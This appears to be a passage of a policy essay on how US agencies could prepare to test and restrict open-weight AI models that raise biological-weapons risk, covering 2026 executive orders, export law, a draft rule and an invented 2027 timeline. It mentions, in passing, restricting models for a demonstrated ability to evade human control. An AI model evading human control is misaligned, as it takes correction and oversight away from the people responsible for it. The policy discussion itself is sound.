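| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain closed models, for example on biological data.

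Suppose someone with a master's degree could, with a model's help, make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. Officials would consider restricting models or materials. If Congress then regulated the suppliers heavily, officials would not need to do anything more about people with that level of training, even though the model was just as capable. But if the model improved until a hobbyist could make the weapon, regulating suppliers would no longer be enough, and officials would consider restricting models.

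For viruses, the grid's result is uncertain as of December 2026. US suppliers of synthetic DNA work under mostly voluntary screening rules, which puts them in the second or third row. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that the average adult still can't succeed, but nobody has run a trial of that size with people who have a few years of training. If a biologist with a master's degree could succeed, the grid wouldn't settle whether to control models or materials, and officials would have to decide for themselves. Mandatory DNA screening would cost less than controlling models.

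NTIA meant the example only as an illustration, and an agency would have to change it substantially. Degrees are a poor threshold because no test score corresponds to a master's degree. A better threshold would be a trial result, such as half of a group of biology graduates completing the core laboratory tasks with the model and only a tenth completing them without it. This would also measure marginal risk, which the grid omits. Enhanced viruses would need their own indicators because NTIA treats new weapons that experts might create with design tools as a separate risk. NTIA also left open which agency would decide, and how quickly.

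### The June 2 order and the August framework

In 2026 the government created a standing procedure of this kind for hacking. On June 2 the president signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that the president had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy in May because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead.

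The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

This gives the government an indicator and a threshold for hacking, but the only response is early access. Section 3(c) bars using the order as authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft already excluded mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used its separate export powers against Anthropic.

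The order does not cover biology, and health agencies have no named role in it. Commerce, which houses both BIS and CAISI, has only an advisory role.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. Most public details come from people familiar with an August 4 meeting between the White House and technology companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the review applies to closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight ones. The definition of "state-of-the-art" is loose enough that a company and the White House could disagree about whether a model qualifies. Axios' *What Trump's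 AI framework means for China* adds that an explicit clause prevents the framework from restricting open models once they are released.

The framework is secret, so the reasons for the exemption are known only indirectly. Ramkumar described the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework depends on companies cooperating before release, so it was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

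Hoefer's argument explains why Chinese models are outside the framework but not why American ones are. Reflection AI could give officials its weights for 30 days as easily as Anthropic can. Early access would also be more useful for open-weight models, because their developers cannot fix them after publication. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and a rival may release something better during a month's wait.

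Officials can still get some warning about open models from the closed models they review. The warning covers only hacking, and it works only if the people who see the classified results share them with an agency that deals with open models.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four levels of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Some signatories publish open models, so the accord covers a few developers that the August framework leaves out, but it relies on the companies to police themselves.

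*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump has told agencies to use instead of "AI".) These auditors could warn the government about biological risks if their contracts cover those risks and let them share what they find.

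### Testing closed models for biological risk

CAISI, which already tests leading models before release, is the natural agency to monitor closed models for dangerous biological abilities. The Energy Department's national laboratories could contribute supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists cleared for weapons work. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a project to study how AI could help people do laboratory biology.

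The June order made the NSA responsible for deciding when a model's hacking ability matters. An equivalent for biology could make CAISI responsible for a small set of tests, with a threshold for each, and require it to tell named people at other agencies within a day when a model crosses one. CAISI would also need up-to-date scores for the best public models, so it could compare a new model with them in days.

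Laboratory evidence is the slowest to gather because a new trial takes about six months. Officials could shorten the wait by running trials continuously, perhaps two a year, with the best models available at the time. The latest result would then be at most a few months old when a worrying model appeared. This would be expensive, but it would produce the evidence that both sides of the debate say they want.

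Judging the results of a model evaluation takes experts who can tell whether a model's plan would work or merely sounds right. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department, which oversee laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, employ such experts, as does the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's virology. A virologist who has never seen a model evaluation will need time to learn, so the agencies would have to choose and train reviewers well before an emergency and give them permission to drop other work.

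NTIA also wanted the government to hire social scientists and lawyers. The June order expanded hiring of cybersecurity specialists through a program called the US Tech Force. A similar program for biology would need far fewer people, because only a few models a year would require close review.

### When export law obstructs the tests

Companies need foreign experts for these tests, but existing export rules can make it harder to work with them. Bloomfield and colleagues explained in December 2025 that an American tester in Washington who sends results containing controlled information to a British colleague in Palo Alto is making a deemed export to Britain.

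Two sets of rules can apply. Under the EAR, many transfers of biological technology to citizens of Australia Group countries need no license, and an exception covers some work with foreign governments on biodefense. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover biological agents designed or modified for military use and require authorization for almost any release of related technical data to a foreigner. Canada, Britain and Australia have some exemptions from the ITAR, but not for information about biological agents, so even an informal conversation with a Canadian about how a model could help someone weaponize anthrax might need approval.

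The testers may not know which rules apply, because they don't know what the model will produce. Just Security notes that frontier models can probably generate ITAR-controlled information. One round of testing could therefore require several authorizations, each for a different person, from two agencies. Getting them can take longer than the testing, so a company has to delay the release, leave out the foreign experts and accept a worse test, or risk prosecution. Improving the safeguards afterward may involve further exports.

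Bloomfield and colleagues rely mainly on legal analysis and name no company that regulators have punished for a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute tests American models, so the rules don't prevent all such work. But in an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing." A cautious company lawyer can also keep a foreign virologist off a project even if no regulator intervenes.

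Bloomfield and colleagues first propose joint guidance from BIS and the State Department. The agencies would explain which licenses evaluators can use, guarantee a response time, and confirm that genuine safety tests don't break the rule against helping weapons programs. Second, they propose an exception in each agency's rules for approved organizations that work with specialists from low-risk countries. These organizations would have to screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. Companies can already apply for multi-year authorizations that cover repeated transfers to named people. Bloomfield and colleagues want the same changes for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which companies usually run at the same time.

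They would keep the underlying controls, partly because a company that could be liable for what its public chatbot tells foreigners has a reason to test it carefully. Guidance is probably the easiest of these preparations, since it needs no new law and no agreement about how dangerous open models are. It would become more important if BIS controlled weights, because a British tester might then need a license for the model as well as for its answers. Any draft rule should therefore include an exception for testing.

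### A rule ready to sign

BIS would draft the control. It has not published any draft for open weights. Officials could start by combining an amended definition of "published" with a temporary classification, which is probably the fastest ordinary legal route. They could borrow some wording from the repealed entry 4E091.

The draft would leave blanks for the name of the test and the score, because officials will not know which ability is worrying until it appears. The rest could be final:

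- **Scope:** the types of model that a developer must submit before publishing, and the types it never has to submit
- **License criteria:** what the model adds to public ones, whether a hosted service would meet the same need, and who would receive the weights
- **Deadlines:** how long the agency has to test the model and decide, and what happens if it is late
- **Exceptions:** safety testing, defensive research and outbreaks
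- **Expiry:** a date on which the rule ends unless BIS presents new evidence

The Defense, State and Energy Departments review ordinary export licenses, so they should agree to the criteria beforehand rather than argue about them while the deadline runs. Publishing the draft for comment would let developers point out mistakes, such as a definition that accidentally covers harmless protein models. BIS is usually allowed to skip public comment, but a draft has no urgency that would justify doing so.

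Lawyers at BIS and the Justice Department would check the draft against the First Amendment and the statutory protection for informational materials. NTIA suggests that a restriction based on something non-expressive, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression. That reasoning favors testing whether a model can operate laboratory robots over testing how well it answers questions about viruses. If the rule included the court safeguards proposed for licensing speech, government lawyers would have only days to file a case, so they would need expert statements and most of a brief ready in advance.

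### Foreign releases, developers and allies

Before restricting an American model, officials need to know whether a foreign developer is about to publish an equivalent. This is a job for the intelligence agencies, though much of the information is public. Chinese companies publish papers about their models and sometimes, as with Kimi K3, announce a release before posting the weights. A small foreign university group with unusual virus data would be harder to notice. Virologists who read the same journals and attend the same conferences as the group might hear of its work before an intelligence analyst did.

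The agencies would also have to share what they know with whoever makes the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require the Department of Homeland Security to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence on emergency shutdown orders, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

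Officials also need a way to reach developers and hosting sites at short notice. For hacking, the June order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. For biology, CAISI could keep a list of people at each developer, cloud company and hosting site who can answer calls on weekends and have the authority to delay an upload. A call takes little effort and might settle a question that would otherwise lead to a letter.

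The government's contacts are probably weakest with the developers that a control on open weights would affect most. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the August framework. University groups that build biological tools are even less likely to have a lobbyist in Washington. The NIH could reach many of them through its research grants, and Hugging Face could show a notice to anyone who uploads a genome model.

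The State Department represents the United States in the Australia Group, where it could propose a common test for biological models and a way to share results. Secrecy could make that difficult. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the August framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's testers could lose early access to some of the models they are best placed to evaluate.

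### Rehearsals and access for researchers

A plan that nobody has practiced usually has gaps. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a large exercise that simulated a flu pandemic, and participants were often unsure which agency was in charge. Many of the same problems appeared during COVID-19 a few months later, so an exercise helps only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals.

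For open models, officials could spend two days rehearsing their response to an invented test result, with a real developer playing itself and a judge reviewing the application for an order. Some rehearsals should involve a false alarm, in which the second laboratory can't repeat the result, because officials who have practiced only imposing restrictions may find it harder to stop.

Agencies would also need to decide in advance who can keep using a restricted model. A vaccine laboratory, for instance, may need the model most during an outbreak of an unfamiliar virus, when it may also be most dangerous. NTIA recommended keeping the option of structured access, in which approved researchers use a model under set conditions. The NIH and BIS could maintain a list of approved institutions, decide on new applicants within two weeks, and automatically approve work on a current outbreak.

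Such a list could easily favor large institutions that already have security staff. A small company designing a vaccine on rented computers might be just as trustworthy but have nobody to fill in the forms. The government could pay for a hosted version of the model for these users, which would also spare them the work of protecting the weights.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has gone further than the United States in publishing test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, studies hacking and biological risks. In July 2026 it published its estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking, along with reasons to doubt it. Anyone planning a response could use or dispute that estimate. The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible.

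Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed test of dangerous abilities may help an attacker. But an agency can publish scores and general methods while keeping the test tasks private.

AISI has no power to stop a release, and a different British department issues export licenses. The United States may have an advantage because CAISI and BIS both belong to Commerce, so the same secretary can order them to work together. But the two did not appear to be working closely in July, when BIS's chief referred lawmakers' questions about the Anthropic evaluation to CAISI. Other countries are building similar bodies, including Germany, whose National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI (2026).

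### A warning in January and a release in June

In this invented scenario, an American open model matches a closed one four months after the closed model's release. CAISI's test measures how many of the steps in making a harmless virus an AI model can complete with laboratory robots and no human help. In the prepared version, BIS has a draft rule and the agencies have agreed on a threshold of 70%.

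| Date in 2027 | With preparation | Without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | A closed model scores 80% in testing before release. CAISI alerts BIS and the health agencies the same day. | CAISI gets the same score but has no threshold. It sends a report to Commerce. |
| February 1 | The company releases the closed model with filters. | The company does the same. |
| February 11 | A national laboratory has repeated the test, and virologists agree that the result matters. | Officials disagree about the result and order a laboratory trial, which will take until August. |
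| March 11 | BIS fills in the blanks and puts the rule into force. | BIS starts drafting a rule, which will take about a year. |
| May 3 | A US developer submits an open model that it wants to publish on June 1. | The developer prepares its release without telling the government. |
| May 17 | The open model has scored 76% without safeguards, against 40% for the best public model. BIS objects and asks a court for an order. | Officials still don't know about the model. |
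| May 21 | Both sides prepare evidence for the judge. | The developer announces the release. Officials ask for a copy and begin testing it. |
| May 31 | The weights remain private while the case continues. | Commerce sends the developer a letter without published criteria. |
| June 1 | The planned release date passes. | The developer obeys the letter, challenges it, or publishes because it believes the letter is invalid. |
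| July 16 | The judge has to decide by this date. | If the weights are public, no decision can recall them. |

In the prepared version, the rule takes effect almost twelve weeks before the planned release, which leaves some room for delays. The developer might still win, in which case it would have lost about six weeks and received a written explanation of why. In the unprepared version, the government might also stop the release, but only if somebody notices the announcement and the developer accepts a letter with a doubtful legal basis.

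The test in May is the step most likely to go wrong. Cells take days to grow, so two weeks is very little time for a laboratory test, even with robots. CAISI would need a contract with a laboratory that already has the equipment, cells and trained staff. If the first run failed, it would probably have to ask the court for more time.

Suppose instead that a Chinese developer had posted a model on April 20 that scored 78%. In the prepared version, the comparison in May would show that the American model added nothing, and its developer could publish on June 1 as planned. In the unprepared version, nobody would have decided whether foreign models count, so the letter might go out anyway.

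The prepared version also handles a false alarm better. If the national laboratory had failed to repeat the January result, BIS would have left the draft unused in February, before it affected any developer. But the scenario depends on a closed model coming first. For a biological design tool with no closed predecessor, officials would need a notice requirement already in force.

### Secrecy, favoritism and expiry dates

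The same preparations would help an official who wanted to misuse the power. Secrecy quickly became a problem with the August framework. It was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, and when Conner listed basic questions in mid-October about which models it covers and who has seen it. Stan reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Large companies that have read the rules can design their releases around them, while a new competitor has to guess what they require.

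The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives examples of how officials could play favorites. They could let one political party use a powerful model before an election and keep it from the other, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor. They could also demand changes to what a model says about politics before approving its release. The examples are hypothetical and come from a liberal think tank that strongly opposes the administration, but they could happen under any president. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, which shows that companies will change a launch without a formal order.

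Officials could favor some open-weight developers over others, for example by approving a large company's model after a quiet meeting while leaving a university's application unanswered. Agencies would make this harder if they published their criteria, ruled for the applicant when they missed a deadline, and kept a public record of every decision, with dangerous details removed. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US department, could check whether similar models had been treated similarly.

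Several proposals in Congress would put limits like these into law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The next month, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

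By December 4, three more detailed proposals were under discussion, though none was law: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

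The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the clearest limits on emergency orders. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a developer could request a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some private letters like Lutnick's, but Commerce could argue that it was acting for another reason, such as keeping a model from foreign military intelligence. A law about frontier models might also not cover small biological design tools, so officials would still have to rely on export law for those.

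Expiry dates also need careful design, because officials can renew a temporary power out of habit. The statute behind US export controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the rules in force until 2018 by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. A control on a model's weights should therefore expire unless the agency retests the model and shows that it is still more dangerous than publicly available ones. Open models improve within months, so many controls would probably not meet that standard at their first renewal.
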